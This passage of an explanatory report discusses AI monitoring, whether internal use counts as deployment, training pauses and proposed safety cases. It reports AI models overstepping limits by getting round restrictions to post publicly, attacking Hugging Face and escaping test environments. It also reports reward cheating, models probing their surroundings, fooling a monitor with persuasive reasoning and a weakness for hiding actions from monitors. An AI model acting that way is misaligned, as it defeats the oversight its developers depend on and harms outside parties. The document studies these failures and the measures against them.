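The monitoring also uses about a fifth as much computing power as what it monitors. A model's reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it. Anthropic found that one of its new types of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning was persuasive enough to convince the monitor that nothing was real.

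### Whether internal use is deployment

Companies also use unreleased models for their own work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which the company used internally on a limited basis, under monitoring. The model behaved in ways that earlier tests had not revealed. In one exercise, it was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post the result only on the company's internal chat, but the contest rules called for a public post. The model spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions and posted publicly.

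OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model and turned the failures into new tests. It also added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions, because each step can look acceptable even when the whole sequence is not. It then restored limited access, and by 20 July it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in several weeks. On the same day, it linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal use and the most advanced training runs, and did not monitor every evaluation in the same way.

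OpenAI calls this internal use "deployment", and there is a good case for doing so. Employees who rely on a model for everyday work are using it for its intended purpose, with no planned end. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also counts applying a system to real-world tasks as deployment, and its authors mainly had internal use in mind. An internal model may also have access to sensitive systems that an ordinary customer's model would never reach. If only public release counted as deployment, a developer could spend years using a model it never meant to release, and no rule on deployment would apply.

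Internal use, however, resembles a trial in that a company can list the users, watch every session and stop the model at once. OpenAI also learned about the failures through internal use. If it had needed the same approval as for a public release, it would have had to prove the model safe before collecting much of the evidence. Classifying internal use as deployment would not have helped Hugging Face either, because the agents that attacked it were taking a test.

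The first weeks of limited, monitored use are probably best described as a field trial, and open-ended daily use as deployment. But the risk to outsiders depends more on what the model can reach than on this distinction, so checks on access should apply to field trials, deployment and evaluations. OpenAI has moved partway toward this. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models released to the public and "in some cases" internal ones, where the risk comes from a model evading oversight. For its Astra model, OpenAI also required an evaluation of the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as intended, before wider internal use.

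### The pauses and the proposal for safety cases

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day its review began. It later paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold.

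Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Models act on real computers while they learn, so a training run needs containment as much as a test does. Training can also teach a model bad habits. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded the research model for cheating, and that the model probed its surroundings more often as training continued.

In September a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these documents would be safety cases, like the ones California requires from companies that test driverless cars. Safety cases come from safety-critical industries,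 as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

The proposal addresses the right stage, since the research model caused damage without ever being a product. But training changes the model, so an argument that was sound when a run began may not hold a month later, and the developer would have to renew it. The proposal's value also depends on who judges the argument. The RotaTeq trial was convincing because outsiders could stop it, and a company that approved its own safety case would have no such check.

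The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of the strengthened environments. Some escaped and reached the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they had used. This is a sensible way to test containment, but it reveals only the weaknesses that current agents can find, and the environments must also contain the next model.

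The outside evaluators METR and Redwood announced on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several further weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. By then OpenAI had also informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity involving its agents.
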